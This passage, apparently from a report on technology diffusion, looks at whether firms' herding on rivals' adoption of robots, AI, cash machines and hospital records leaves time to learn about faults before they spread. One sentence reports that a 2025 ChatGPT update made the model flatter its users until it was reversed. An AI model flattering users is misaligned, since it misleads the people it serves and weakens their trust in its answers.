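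Each firm guessed what share of similar firms in its own country had invested in AI by June 2025, and what share had done so in Germany, France and Italy. The researchers told half the firms both actual figures, which came from an earlier round of the same survey. Each domestic figure was based on an average of 56 firms, but the smallest group had only three. Every firm then forecast its competitors' investment over the next twelve months and said what share of its own total investment it expected to spend on AI.

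Firms again guessed too low, by 14 points for domestic firms and 7 for foreign ones. They believed the three large economies were ahead of their own country, although six of the twelve countries were above the three-country average. The information raised forecasts by 4.3 points for domestic firms and 3.3 for foreign ones. The share of investment that firms planned for AI rose from 8.33 to 10.13 per cent, an increase of about a fifth that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

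Only the domestic figure seems to have affected firms' plans. When a firm expected the share of domestic competitors investing in AI to be one point higher, it raised its own planned AI share by 0.570 points. The estimate for foreign competitors was −0.224, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, even though the foreign figure did change firms' forecasts. The contrast also makes it less likely that managers gave higher answers merely to please the interviewer, because a high foreign figure would have encouraged them to do the same.

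The domestic result suggests that competitive herding among adopters may weaken at national borders. If so, many firms in a country where AI spreads late could remain unexposed while firms elsewhere discover a fault. But the trial did not study developers, which often sell in many countries at once.

The trial also provides little evidence that firms not yet using AI would start. About three quarters of uninformed firms already expected to spend something on it. When Baumann and colleagues looked only at whether a firm planned any AI investment, the domestic slope was 0.544 but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Among firms already using AI, the slope for planned spending was 0.561. Among firms not using it, the domestic figure barely changed forecasts of domestic competitors. The foreign figure did change those forecasts, but the trial can't separate the effects of domestic and foreign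 forecasts for these firms, so their domestic slope of 0.504 is too uncertain to interpret.

The clearest finding is therefore that firms already using AI planned to spend more on it. This is more relevant to how easily firms could drop a faulty system than to how many firms the fault would reach.

The two trials also provide little evidence about how firms respond when they learn their rivals are less advanced than they thought, because few firms had overestimated their rivals. Baumann and colleagues report that those few lowered their planned AI investment after learning the truth, but they infer this from a straight line fitted mostly to firms that had underestimated their rivals. UCLA Anderson Review's *Who Cares When Foreigners Adopt AI?*, a summary of the research, reports that firms that had overestimated their rivals generally left their plans unchanged. Whether holding back a few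 leaders would slow other firms depends partly on how firms respond when they learn their rivals are less advanced.

### Why the AI results differ

| Trial | Plan measured | Uninformed firms | Informed firms | Slope (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cullen and colleagues | Any use of robots by 2027 | 37.6% | 44.3% | 0.704 (0.201) |
| Cullen and colleagues | Any use of predictive AI by 2027 | 48.1% | 50.2% | 0.020 (0.245) |
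| Cullen and colleagues | Any use of generative AI by 2027 | 52.2% | 52.0% | 0.066 (0.232) |
| Baumann and colleagues | Share of investment going to AI in the next 12 months | 8.33% | 10.13% | 0.570 (0.167) for domestic competitors, −0.224 (0.158) for foreign ones |

Cullen and colleagues suggest that firms respond less to rivals' use of AI than of robots because AI is newer and many of its users are only experimenting. They conclude that competitors influence each other more when a technology is mature. The ECB trial makes this harder to believe, because firms in the trial responded to news about AI while the technology was still new.

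More likely, the two trials measured different things. The Italian survey asked whether a firm would use AI at all by 2027, and even a small experiment counted as use. About half the uninformed firms already planned to use each kind of AI, and a firm that responded to the news by expanding an existing plan would have given the same answer as before. The ECB survey could detect this because it asked about spending. When Baumann and colleagues reduced the outcome to a yes or no, as in the Italian survey, their result was no longer significant.

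The information differed too. Italian firms were told how many competitors used AI or robots, with no separate figure for AI. A manufacturer told that 59 per cent of its rivals had adopted might reasonably have thought of robots. ECB respondents received figures for AI alone more than half a year later, while AI use was growing quickly.

Nothing suggests that Italian firms are unusually indifferent to AI. In the ECB trial, the domestic slope was 0.981 for Germany, France and Italy together and 0.515 for the other nine countries, although both estimates are imprecise. The results of the two trials may also be compatible, because the margin of error for the Italian slope extends to about 0.5 for either kind of AI.

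### From one firm's response to a whole industry

If each firm responds to its rivals and they respond in turn, a small initial change can grow. Suppose a subsidy raises every firm's probability of adopting by one percentage point. Each firm then expects its rivals to adopt more and raises its own probability by a further b points, where b is the slope. That leads to another rise of b² points, and so on. The total is

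1 + b + b² + b³ + … = 1/(1 − b)

as long as b is between zero and one. With the robot slope of 0.704, the total is about 3.4 points, of which the subsidy accounts for one and firms' responses to each other for the other 2.4.

The increase would be gradual. If each round of responses took a year, half of the increase would have happened after one year and three quarters after three years. A warning that took three years to reach firms would therefore come too late for most of the adoption caused by the subsidy.

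The 3.4 figure is only suggestive, partly because the formula magnifies any error in the slope. Lowering the robot slope by one standard error gives a total of 2.0, and raising it by one gives 10.5. The upper end of the slope's 95 per cent confidence interval is above one, where the formula gives no finite answer.

The slope also relates two slightly different measures. Firms forecast how many rivals would use AI or robots, while the outcome is their own use of robots. If a rival that already uses AI buys a robot, the share using either technology stays the same. Each round of firms responding to one another would therefore be somewhat weaker than the slope implies.

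Firms would also have to notice what their rivals do. The robot slope measures the response to a change in expectations, and firms in the trial had expectations about their rivals that were far from the truth. For each percentage point by which a firm had underestimated its rivals, learning the actual share raised its probability of planning to use robots by only 0.242 points. If firms learned of each new rise in adoption only through a published figure like this one, competitive herding would multiply the initial change by 1/(1 − 0.242), or about 1.3, instead of more than tripling it.

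Firms' ignorance of one another currently weakens competitive herding, at least where they would respond to rivals if they knew more. Both research teams suggest information campaigns as a cheap way to speed up the spread of new technologies. But a regulator who wants time to find faults would worry that publishing rivals' adoption rates may remove a source of delay.

The formula cannot be applied to the ECB slope of 0.570, which relates the share of competitors investing in AI to the share of a firm's own investment budget that goes to AI. If every firm moves another 0.57 per cent of its budget into AI, the number of firms investing may not change, so the second round cannot be calculated without a way to convert budget shares into numbers of investing firms.

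### Plans and purchases

Both trials measured what firms said they would do. A firm that says it plans to buy robots may later find them too expensive, fail to get a loan or change its mind. The UCLA summary says factories in the Italian trial "initiated" robot installations, but Cullen and colleagues recorded only intentions.

The Italian firms' own plans don't match what they expected of each other, which is a reason for caution. Among uninformed firms, 52 per cent planned to use generative AI by 2027, but on average they expected only 19 per cent of similar firms to use any AI or robots by then. Firms must have been too optimistic about their own plans, too pessimistic about their rivals', or both. If the information also made some firms exaggerate their plans, the slope for actual purchases would be lower than the slope for plans.

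Cullen described a plan to survey many of the same firms about twelve months after the experiment and ask whether they had adopted. The team also hoped to link the answers to employment and tax records. Customs and value-added tax data could show whether informed firms became more likely to buy from companies that sell robots. The February 2026 revision of the Italian paper contains no such results and describes both steps as possibilities for a later version.

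### Rivalry, learning and bad news

A firm may respond to its rivals' adoption because it fears losing customers or because it takes their choice as evidence that the technology works. Either reason can lead it to adopt sooner, but only the first involves rivalry. Both teams looked for differences between markets, since fear of losing customers should matter less to a firm with little competition.

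The two trials gave conflicting results on market concentration. In Italy, the slope for robots was somewhat higher in concentrated markets, where a few firms make most of the sales, than in less concentrated ones (0.734 against 0.567). In the ECB trial, the slope for AI was higher in less concentrated markets (0.803 against 0.418). None of the Italian differences is statistically significant, and the ECB estimate for less concentrated markets is unreliable because the trial could not clearly separate the effects of domestic and foreign forecasts for those firms. The results on firm size are more consistent. The slope was higher for Italian firms with small market shares (0.929 against 0.358) and for firms with low sales in the ECB trial (0.835 against 0.430), though again with wide margins of error.

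The lack of a response to foreign firms could support either explanation. A bakery in Portugal does not compete with one in Germany, and it may also doubt that what works in Germany will work in Portugal. The ECB slope was higher for firms that exported little and for firms whose products do not easily cross borders, as one would expect if local rivalry mattered. These estimates have the same weakness as those for market concentration.

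Two other trials suggest that the setting may matter. Cullen and colleagues describe an experiment by Menkhoff (2025), who gave German firms information about the productivity gains from AI and about adoption in their industry. The firms came to expect more from AI and adopted more of it. Because the information covered the benefits of AI as well as its popularity, the increase need not reflect concern about rivals. Abebe and colleagues (2025) tested whether competition affected Ethiopian firms' willingness to invest in management training, and found that the firms did not feel threatened by it. Training managers differs from buying AI, but the result shows that firms in the same market don't always race each other.

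The distinction between rivalry and learning matters when a technology fails. A firm that follows its rivals because their choice suggests the technology works should hold back when there is evidence that it has failed them. A firm that follows them because it fears losing customers may adopt the technology anyway, especially while the rivals keep using it.

None of these trials told firms that early adopters had had poor results. The Italian and ECB firms learned how many others had adopted, and nearly all of them found they were further behind than they had thought. To test gradual deployment directly, researchers could tell a random half of firms how often early users of an AI system had suffered serious failures or abandoned it, then record which firms postponed their own purchases. They could also vary what firms learn about rivals' adoption, to see whether competitive pressure makes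 firms discount the warning.

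## Field data on how rivals' adoption affects timing

Purchase records go back decades and cover banks, shops, factories and hospitals. They show the year in which each firm and each of its rivals adopted a technology, but economists have to infer from these records why adoptions bunched together.

### Estimating a rival's effect

Most of these studies estimate a hazard rate, the probability that a firm adopts in a given year if it has not done so already. A typical version is

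h = exp(β₀ + β₁ × size + β₂ × price + β₃ × K)

where K is the number of rivals already using the technology. Researchers look for the values of β that best fit the recorded dates. If β₃ is 0.1, each additional rival raises a firm's chance of adopting that year by about a tenth. Firms that never adopt stay in the data, because every year in which they hold out is also evidence about the hazard rate.

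A common shock can produce a positive β₃ even without herding. Suppose there are 100 busy towns and 100 quiet ones, each with two banks. A cash machine saves more money in a busy town, so a bank there has a 30 per cent chance of installing one each year, compared with 5 per cent in a quiet town. No bank's decision depends on what the other bank in its town does.

In the second year, 25 per cent of the banks whose rival installed a machine in the first year adopt, compared with 14 per cent of those whose rival did not. The rival's machine has no effect on anyone, but it is a sign that the town is busy. In the first group, 82 per cent of the banks are in busy towns, compared with 35 per cent in the second. A researcher who could not tell which towns were busy would conclude that a rival's adoption raises a bank's chance of adopting by more than 80 per cent.

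A falling price creates the same difficulty. K rises over the same years, so a researcher without price data will credit the price's effect to K. The International Growth Centre, a research organisation, describes this problem in *Spillovers in technology adoption*, a summary of a trial in Pakistan, and adds that researchers rarely have direct measures of the technology firms use.

### Cash machines, scanners and machine tools

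Hannan and McDowell (1987), in *Rival Precedence and the Dynamics of Technology Adoption*, studied when US banks installed cash machines. A bank was more likely to install them once its rivals had. The estimates controlled for wages, market growth, market concentration, bank size and time. Some of these controls could account for differences between busy and quiet towns, but only to the extent that they capture what made a cash machine worth having. Their earlier study of cash machines, *The Determinants of Technology Adoption* (1984), found that larger banks adopted sooner.

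Levin, Levin and Meisel (1987), in *A Dynamic Analysis of the Adoption of a New Technology*, used two hazard models to test whether market structure affected supermarkets' adoption of optical checkout scanners differently as the technology spread through the industry. In a 1992 study of grocery stores, they found that a firm's hazard rate of adoption rose when a rival adopted. According to Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, they argued that information reached firms through customers. For example, shoppers used to scanners in one shop might have accepted them more readily in the next.

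The most detailed of the classic studies is of computer numerically controlled (CNC) machine tools, which cut metal under the control of a built-in computer. *Rank, Stock, Order and Epidemic Effects in the Diffusion of New Process Technologies* (Karshenas and Stoneman, 1990; published in a journal in 1993) uses a 1981 survey of British engineering and metalworking plants. The data cover 1,056 plants in nine industries from the first recorded adoption in 1968 to the end of 1980, by which time 267 plants had adopted CNC tools.

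They tested several explanations of staggered adoption against each other. Plants might differ in how much they gain from the technology. Each adoption might make the next less profitable, as in Reinganum's model. Firms might race to adopt early, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's model. Or knowledge of the technology might spread from users to non-users like an infection.

The hazard rate rose with K, whereas it would have fallen if each adoption had made the next less profitable. In the estimates that treat the nine industries separately, a plant's chance of adopting CNC tools was about 6 per cent higher for each additional plant using them in its industry, and about three quarters higher for ten more.

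Time had an even stronger effect. With prices, plant size and the number of users held constant, doubling the number of years since 1968 multiplied the hazard rate by about 17. Karshenas and Stoneman read this as strong evidence that knowledge spread from user to user. They knew their model omitted some relevant differences between plants, but argued that such omissions would normally make the hazard rate seem to fall over time, because the plants most likely to adopt do so first, leaving those less likely to.

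That argument works for differences that stay fixed, but not for unmeasured factors that improved every year, such as the quality of the machines or the supply of people who could program them. These would raise every plant's hazard rate together, even if no plant learned from another.

The effect of K is open to a similar doubt. Industries in which CNC tools were especially useful would have had more users and more non-users about to buy, as the busy towns did. Karshenas and Stoneman controlled for output growth and market concentration, but not for how useful the tools were in each industry. Their estimates for the whole sample are even harder to interpret, because there every plant has the same K in any given year, so K is another quantity that rises with time.

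Their findings on price are easier to accept. Plants waited when they could expect the machines to become cheaper. A typical yearly fall in price (11 points on an index that stood at 100 in 1975) cut the chance of adopting now by almost half. Karshenas and Stoneman criticised Hannan and McDowell's method as "myopic" because it accounts for whether adoption is profitable today but not whether waiting would be more profitable.

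### Learning or racing

All three teams found that adoption by some firms speeds up adoption by others, and each attributed this to something that passes between firms. Hannan and McDowell pointed to spillovers, Levin and colleagues to information carried by customers, and Karshenas and Stoneman to epidemic effects. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler offer preemption as a simpler explanation of all three results.

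Karshenas and Stoneman tested whether firms race to adopt. A firm that cares about its place in the queue should hurry when many others are about to adopt, so they checked whether the hazard rate was higher in years just before a large number of adoptions. When they counted adoptions across the whole sample, it was higher for 85 per cent of plants. When they counted only adoptions in a plant's own industry, the relationship was still statistically significant as a whole, but the hazard rate was lower in those years for 70 per cent of plants. They concluded that there was little support for racing.

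This is evidence against preemption in machine tools, but it is not decisive. In an industry with over a hundred plants, many never compete for the same customer, so an industry-wide average would hide a race between three of them. The data also give only the year of adoption. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler note that yearly data make clusters hard to identify, because two firms that adopted in the same year may have done so on the same day or eleven months apart. They point to work by Kaniovski and Peneder, who used social security records to date a firm's entry into a market to the day it hired its first employee.

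One way around the problem is to find a pattern that a race would produce and a common shock would not. *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* does this for American drive-in cinemas between 1945 and 1957. Owners could expect few cinemas ever to open in a small town and many to open in a large one. Only in mid-sized towns could an owner hope to deter a rival by opening early. If owners were racing, early openings should therefore follow an uneven pattern as towns get larger, with mid-sized towns standing out.

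Mid-sized towns stood out because strategic motives raised the number of early entrants there by as much as 50 per cent, but did not change the number of cinemas in the long run. A general boom in cinema-going is unlikely to have favoured mid-sized towns in this way, so this pattern is better evidence of preemption than a positive β₃.

Daily newspapers provide weaker evidence. Hoppe describes David Genesove's study of how US papers adopted offset presses between 1964 and 1967. Where one of two local papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt than other papers. Hoppe takes this as evidence of preemption, since a paper without a rival has nobody to beat. But a town that can no longer support two newspapers may also be a poor place to invest in a new press. If Hoppe is right, rivalry led the first paper in a town to adopt sooner, which in a two-firm race gives the second more time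 to watch the first.

### Rivals that hold each other back

A rival's adoption can also delay a firm's own by taking customers whose business would have paid for its machine, an effect called business stealing. Schmidt-Dengler (2006), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption: The Case of MRI*, tried to separate this effect from preemption. MRI scanners are expensive, and nearby hospitals compete for the patients who need them. Schmidt-Dengler used adoption dates from markets that differed in demand and number of hospitals to estimate what a scanner cost and earned, then simulated how hospitals would have adopted under different forms of competition.

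Competition substantially changed when hospitals adopted. Most of the change came from business stealing, and a small but statistically significant part came from preemption. This suggests that hospitals responded mainly to the patients they would gain or lose, and only a little to the chance to buy before a rival. Unlike a simple comparison of dates, the result depends on the model being roughly right about how hospitals decide.

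Hospitals in the same area also shared insurers. *Managed Care and Technology Adoption in Health Care* found that between 1983 and 1993 MRI spread more slowly where health maintenance organisations, insurers that manage which treatments patients receive, had a larger share of the market. A researcher who ignored insurance would see hospitals adopting together in some areas and holding back together in others, and might mistake either pattern for a reaction to rivals.

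Competition did not bring quick adoption in US steel either. The basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking, dates from 1949. By Hoppe's account, the first major US producer adopted it in 1964, and it made up 12.2 per cent of capacity in 1968 and 80 per cent only in 1980. Hoppe cites Ulrich Doraszelski's argument that firms may have been waiting for the furnace to improve. If so, they delayed for reasons other than rivalry, and competitive pressure was too weak to make them adopt sooner.

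Electric utilities are a useful comparison because most had no direct competitors. According to Hoppe, Nancy Rose and Paul Joskow found that smaller utilities were slower to adopt new generating technology. Firms can therefore adopt at different times simply because they differ in size.

Evidence from older products suggests that developers have less reason to rush than they may think. Hoppe describes research by Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis on 50 markets, where almost half the firms that pioneered a product failed and later entrants were more successful on average. Earlier studies had often left out failed pioneers. In a study of 112 French industrial products, however, followers did better the earlier they entered.

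### Hospital records

Several studies of electronic medical records, which replace a hospital's paper files, deal with common shocks more carefully. In *Strategic Complements or Substitutes?*, Lin (2023) used data on US hospitals from 2006 to 2009 and found strategic complementarity among hospitals in the same market.

Lin used instruments to rule out unobserved features of the market as an explanation. An instrument is something that affects whether rivals adopt but has no other connection to the hospital's own decision. In the two-bank towns, it might be an order from one bank's out-of-state head office for cash machines at all its branches. If the local competitor then becomes more likely to buy one too, the town's busyness cannot be the reason. The method can still mislead if the instrument is flawed, for example if the head office picks towns it expects to grow.

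Wang (2022), in *Competition and Multilevel Technology Adoption*, reached a different conclusion about the same technology. In Wang's model, hospitals choose how advanced a system to adopt and compete most intensely with those at the same level. Competition prompted some hospitals to adopt preemptively and, in markets with two hospitals, greatly deterred the second adopter. These effects would widen the gap between the two hospitals' adoption dates.

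The two findings may apply to different kinds of systems. *Network effects and strategic effects*, a doctoral thesis on US hospitals, found that neighbours' adoption encouraged a hospital to adopt a basic system but discouraged it from adopting a more advanced one. A plausible reason is that basic records become more useful when nearby hospitals can exchange them, while advanced systems are a way to attract patients. If so, herding is more likely with basic systems, which require the least commitment from a hospital.

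Common ownership can also lead hospitals to adopt the same system. Lin's *To follow the market or the parent system* (2023) studied hospital chains from 2005 to 2014 and found that member hospitals tended to choose their chain's preferred supplier, although those with more experience were also open to whichever supplier was popular locally. Two hospitals that buy the same system in the same year may therefore be following their chain's preference. A fault in that system would affect both at once, before either had learned anything from the other.

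Government subsidies also led some hospitals to adopt electronic records at around the same time. Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues (2014), in *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals*, studied HITECH, a federal programme of incentive payments. The share of independent hospitals with electronic records rose from 48 per cent in 2008 to 77 per cent in 2011. They estimate that without the payments it would have reached 67 per cent in 2011 and 77 per cent two years later, so the subsidy accounts for about a third of the increase. The cost was high, at $48 million for each additional hospital, because most of the money went to hospitals that would have adopted anyway.

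### Suppliers, customers and competitors

In studies of a single market, it is hard to tell whether firms copy competitors or learn from a third party they both deal with. *Technology spillovers, diffusion and rivalry in firm networks* (Bilgin, Faia and Ottaviano, 2026) combines Turkish records of which firms buy from which with official data on advanced technology such as robots. When a supplier adopted, its customers became more likely to adopt too, and their productivity rose compared with firms without an adopting supplier.

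Bilgin and colleagues compared firms before and after a supplier's adoption, counting only business relationships that already existed. A firm with fifty suppliers is more likely than a firm with two to be linked to an adopter by chance, so they subtracted the exposure expected given each firm's place in the network. The remaining exposure depends on which suppliers happened to adopt and when.

Customers that bought more from the supplier did not systematically gain more. Cheaper or better parts would probably have helped the biggest buyers most, so Bilgin and colleagues suggest that customers gained knowledge that led them to reorganise. When competitors adopted, firms did worse in the short run, which resembles business stealing. This gives a firm a motive to catch up but less money to do it with.

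These supply links matter for gradual deployment because a customer does not compete with its supplier. It can learn from the supplier how well the machines work and has no competitive reason to ignore bad news. Adoption that spreads along supply chains may therefore be as fast as competitive herding but leave firms better informed. The randomised trial by Cullen and colleagues found that Italian firms planned to use more robots when they expected rivals to, which suggests that supply links and competition can both spread the same technology.

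### How many years adoption took

None of these studies follows a technology from its first user to its last, but several give enough dates to estimate the pace of adoption. The estimates in the last column of the table are based on the assumptions that everyone eventually adopts and that the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows by the same factor every year, which produces a standard S-curve.

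| Technology | Recorded or estimated adoption | Years from first 10% to 90% at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| CNC machine tools, British plants | 8% after 8 years, 25% after 12 | 13 |
| Basic oxygen furnaces, share of US steel capacity | 12% in 1968, 80% in 1980 | 16 |
| Electronic records, independent US hospitals, with subsidies | 48% in 2008, 77% in 2011 | 10 |
| Electronic records, estimate without subsidies | 48% in 2008, 77% in 2013 | 17 |

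The figures are rough. If only half the British plants were ever going to buy CNC tools, the gap between the first tenth of adopters and the last would be about 11 years instead of 13. The survey also covered only plants that were still open in 1981. Over the next five years, 29 per cent of the plants without CNC tools closed, compared with 19 per cent of those with them. If the same was true in the 1970s, the survey missed more non-adopters than adopters, and the tools spread more slowly than the table shows.

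CNC tools spread slowly at first, so few plants would have been exposed to an early fault. Six years after the first British plant adopted the tools, 3 per cent of the plants in the survey were using them. Nearly all the plants would have avoided a fault that took six years to find and fix, and three quarters would have avoided one that took 12 years.

Some technologies spread faster. According to Horn, Sacarny and Zhou, in *Technology Adoption and Market Allocation*, robotic surgery became the dominant form of intensive treatment for prostate cancer in six years. A hospital that bought a robot attracted more prostate cancer patients, some of them from other hospitals, so its competitors had a reason to follow. Adoption still took years, but a problem that went unrecognised for five years would have reached a large share of patients.

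Karshenas and Stoneman's estimates allow only a rough calculation of how much rivals sped up the adoption of CNC tools. The average plant had about 21 users in its own industry, which made it about three times as likely to adopt as it would have been with none. Without that effect, the plant would have reached the same hazard rate about four years later, through the passage of time alone. The true delay could be shorter if part of the apparent effect of rivals reflects a common shock, or longer if some of what the estimates attribute to time is learning from other users.

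A four-year shift is twice the two-year shift produced by hospital subsidies, but the first and last tenths of plants still adopt more than a decade apart. Rivals did not compress adoption across a whole industry into months in any of these cases.

Rivals in the same town may well have adopted within months of each other, which yearly data would not show. But for learning about problems before adopting, the time between adoptions in different parts of the country can matter more than the time between local rivals. A bank that rushed to match its neighbour's cash machines could still have learned from banks elsewhere that had used them for years, if those banks shared what had gone wrong.

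## How AI is spreading among firms, users and developers

AI is spreading through firms somewhat faster than machine tools or electronic hospital records did, but it is still taking years. A new model can reach an existing chatbot's users within days, and rival developers tend to match a new capability within months. The time available to learn from early adopters therefore depends on whether the adopters are firms, users or developers.

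### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks and asks whether they have used AI in the previous two. The latest share is 25.0 per cent, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Part of the rise over the years comes from changes in the question. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share grew from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025, while the bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. The share jumped to about 18 per cent when the bureau began asking about any business function in November 2025.

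The wording changed again in October 2026, when the US Census Bureau, following an executive order, began asking about "Super Intelligence" instead, with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The safest comparison is therefore between surveys that used the November 2025 wording. Over that period, the share of all US businesses using AI rose from 17.3 to 24.6 per cent, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

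Official figures also show AI use rising quickly among European firms. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* cites Eurostat data showing that 20 per cent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up 6.5 points in a year. In Finland the share reached 55 per cent in spring 2026, up 17 points, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). Surveys of workers show a similar rise. Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) reports that the share of euro area workers using AI on the job doubled in two years.

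The table turns these figures into a pace, using the same assumptions as the earlier estimates for machine tools and hospital records.

| Who is counted | Share using AI | Years from first 10% to 90% at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses | 17.3% in November 2025, 24.6% in early October 2026 | 9 |
| US health care and social assistance businesses | 18.1% and 27.6% on the same dates | 7 |
| EU firms with at least 10 employees | 13.5% in 2024, 20% in 2025 | 9 |
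| Finnish enterprises | 38% in 2025, 55% in 2026 | 6 |
| Euro area workers | 26% in 2024, 52% in 2026 | 8 |

That compares with about 13 years for machine tools and ten for subsidised hospital records, but most US businesses could still learn from a fault discovered today. If the response took a year, the share of businesses exposed would rise from 25 to about 36 per cent during that year.

The share of firms using AI understates how many people a fault in it would affect, because large firms adopt first. In early October 2026, 40.7 per cent of US businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1 per cent of those with five to nine. In the winter of 2025–26, the 18 per cent of US firms using AI accounted for 32 per cent of employment, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper.

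### Why surveys disagree

Published adoption rates for the end of 2025 range from 7 to 78 per cent, depending on whom researchers count and what they count as use.

| Survey | What it measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | Firms using AI, each firm counted once | 18% |
| US Census Bureau | The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Atlanta Fed, survey of executives | Firms using AI, weighted by employment | 78% |
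| US household survey | Workers using generative AI on the job | 41% |
| European Central Bank (ECB) | Euro area firms with any use, including pilots | 70% |
| ECB | Firms with moderate or significant use | 38% |
| ECB | Firms with significant use | 7% |

In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) attributes the differences between the US surveys mainly to whom they count. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 per cent of US firms but employ 56 per cent of workers, so a survey that weights firms by employment gives a much higher adoption figure than one that counts each firm once.

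That explains only part of the gap. When the Census Bureau's data are weighted by employment, the share rises from 18 to 32 per cent, which closes less than a quarter of the gap to the Atlanta Fed's 78. Allen suggests several other causes. Firms answering the Census Bureau may think only of substantial use, since the bureau long asked only about production, and about one respondent in ten doesn't know whether the business uses AI. Executives may feel pressure to say that it does. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, add that workers can use AI without their firm having adopted it, and that a firm can adopt AI without its workers using it.

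Commercial figures are higher still, and easy to misread. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026, but its data cover only customers of Ramp, a payments company. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares Ramp's 55.9 per cent with a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI. More than a third of those respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

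The best adoption figure for the timing condition depends on the fault. Confidential documents can leak if even one employee pastes text into a chatbot, so the figure for leaks should include firms with any AI use. A fault that stops production can hurt only firms that have built AI into production, so the figure for that fault should include only those firms.

### Heavy use is rare

Few firms depend on AI so far. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, report that 33 per cent of firms used it very infrequently or in pilots, 31 per cent moderately and 7 per cent significantly. Large firms were more likely to use it than the smallest (87 against 60 per cent), but in every size class 7 to 8 per cent of firms used it significantly.

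Other surveys also show limited use of AI within firms. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of firms used AI, the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and about nine in ten said it had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. In the Census Bureau's data, Bonney and colleagues found that 57 per cent of firms using AI used it in only one to three business functions, most often sales and marketing. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) call US adoption "widespread but shallow" in *AI, Productivity, and Work*.

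Many firms that use AI appear to have spent little on it, so they could stop at little cost. In the twelve countries that Baumann and colleagues studied, about 28 per cent of firms had invested in AI by June 2025, while 70 per cent reported some use that December. Some firms will have invested between those dates, but probably not enough of them to explain the gap.

Light use, however, is a poor test of heavy use. A firm that drafts marketing copy with a chatbot will not discover any faults that appear when the same model handles its orders unsupervised for a month. Only the few heavy users can find those faults. Other firms, including light users, would learn from them. Light users may then move to heavy use faster than newcomers, because they already have accounts and trained staff. None of the surveys yet shows how long that move takes.

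### Bunching within industries

AI use varies widely between industries. In Finland, 96 per cent of enterprises in publishing, content production and information and communications technology (ICT) services used AI in spring 2026, compared with 55 per cent overall. In the United States, more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms use it. The EU's data portal, data.europa.eu, gives 2025 rates of over 60 per cent in information and communication, 40 per cent in professional and scientific services, and generally under 12 per cent in construction, transport and accommodation.

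The differences between sectors are even greater for heavy use. Ferrando and colleagues found that 28 per cent of euro area firms in ICT and research made significant use of AI, compared with 4 per cent of construction firms.

In an industry where 96 per cent of firms already use AI, a warning about a fault that appears in any use would come too late for almost all of them. Builders and hauliers could still learn from the software industry's experience, but only about faults that also matter in their own work. Hauliers, for example, would learn little about AI route planning from a flaw in AI-written code.

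High adoption in one industry does not prove that its firms are herding. Language models are unusually good at writing code, so software firms would adopt them early even if each ignored the others, just as the banks in busy towns bought cash machines. Using German data, Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer (2025), in *Adoption of AI by Firms*, found that firms facing threats from new competitors, rapid technological change or short product life cycles were more likely to adopt AI. This hints at rivalry, but although the estimates allow for broad industry differences, firms in fast-changing markets may simply have more use for AI. The randomised trials described earlier are better evidence that European firms respond to domestic rivals.

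### Chatbots and their users

OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023, a year after its launch, and more than 900 million in February 2026. The number grew about 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, as calculated earlier, a one-year delay in responding nearly triples the share exposed.

Some people adopted ChatGPT early, so those who waited until 2025 could read about its invented citations and other mistakes from the previous two years before signing up. Users do not get that chance when a developer puts a new model into a product they already use.

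In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT for free and paying users. GPT-5 included a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, and software that determined when to use it. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent among free users, and from 7 to 24 per cent among Plus subscribers. Most of these people had been able to choose a reasoning model for months and had not done so, but the new default selected one for them.

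With a change of this kind, T is close to zero. Users are protected mainly by the developer's ability to reverse the change quickly, as OpenAI did within days after an April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users. This does little to prevent harm that builds up unnoticed over months of use.

A developer can also create the missing group of early adopters by giving the new model to a small random sample of users first. With 900 million users, a one per cent sample contains nine million people, and about nine of them would run into a fault that affects one user in a million. Someone still has to notice that the nine complaints have the same cause. A random sample also includes careless users, who are rare among volunteers.

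### How quickly developers follow each other

Staged access loses its effect once a rival offers a comparable system. Comparing the dates when developers first released the same capability is one way to estimate how long that takes.

This comparison covers two capabilities: reasoning models, and agents that operate a computer by reading the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. The developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) names as leading US labs, plus DeepSeek from China. A release counts from the date the developer announced it, if the public could use the system without an individual invitation. Previews and paid plans count.

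| Capability | Developer and system | First release | Days after the first developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | OpenAI, o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | – |
| Reasoning | DeepSeek, R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Reasoning | Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| Reasoning | xAI, Grok 3 | 19 February 2025 | 160 |
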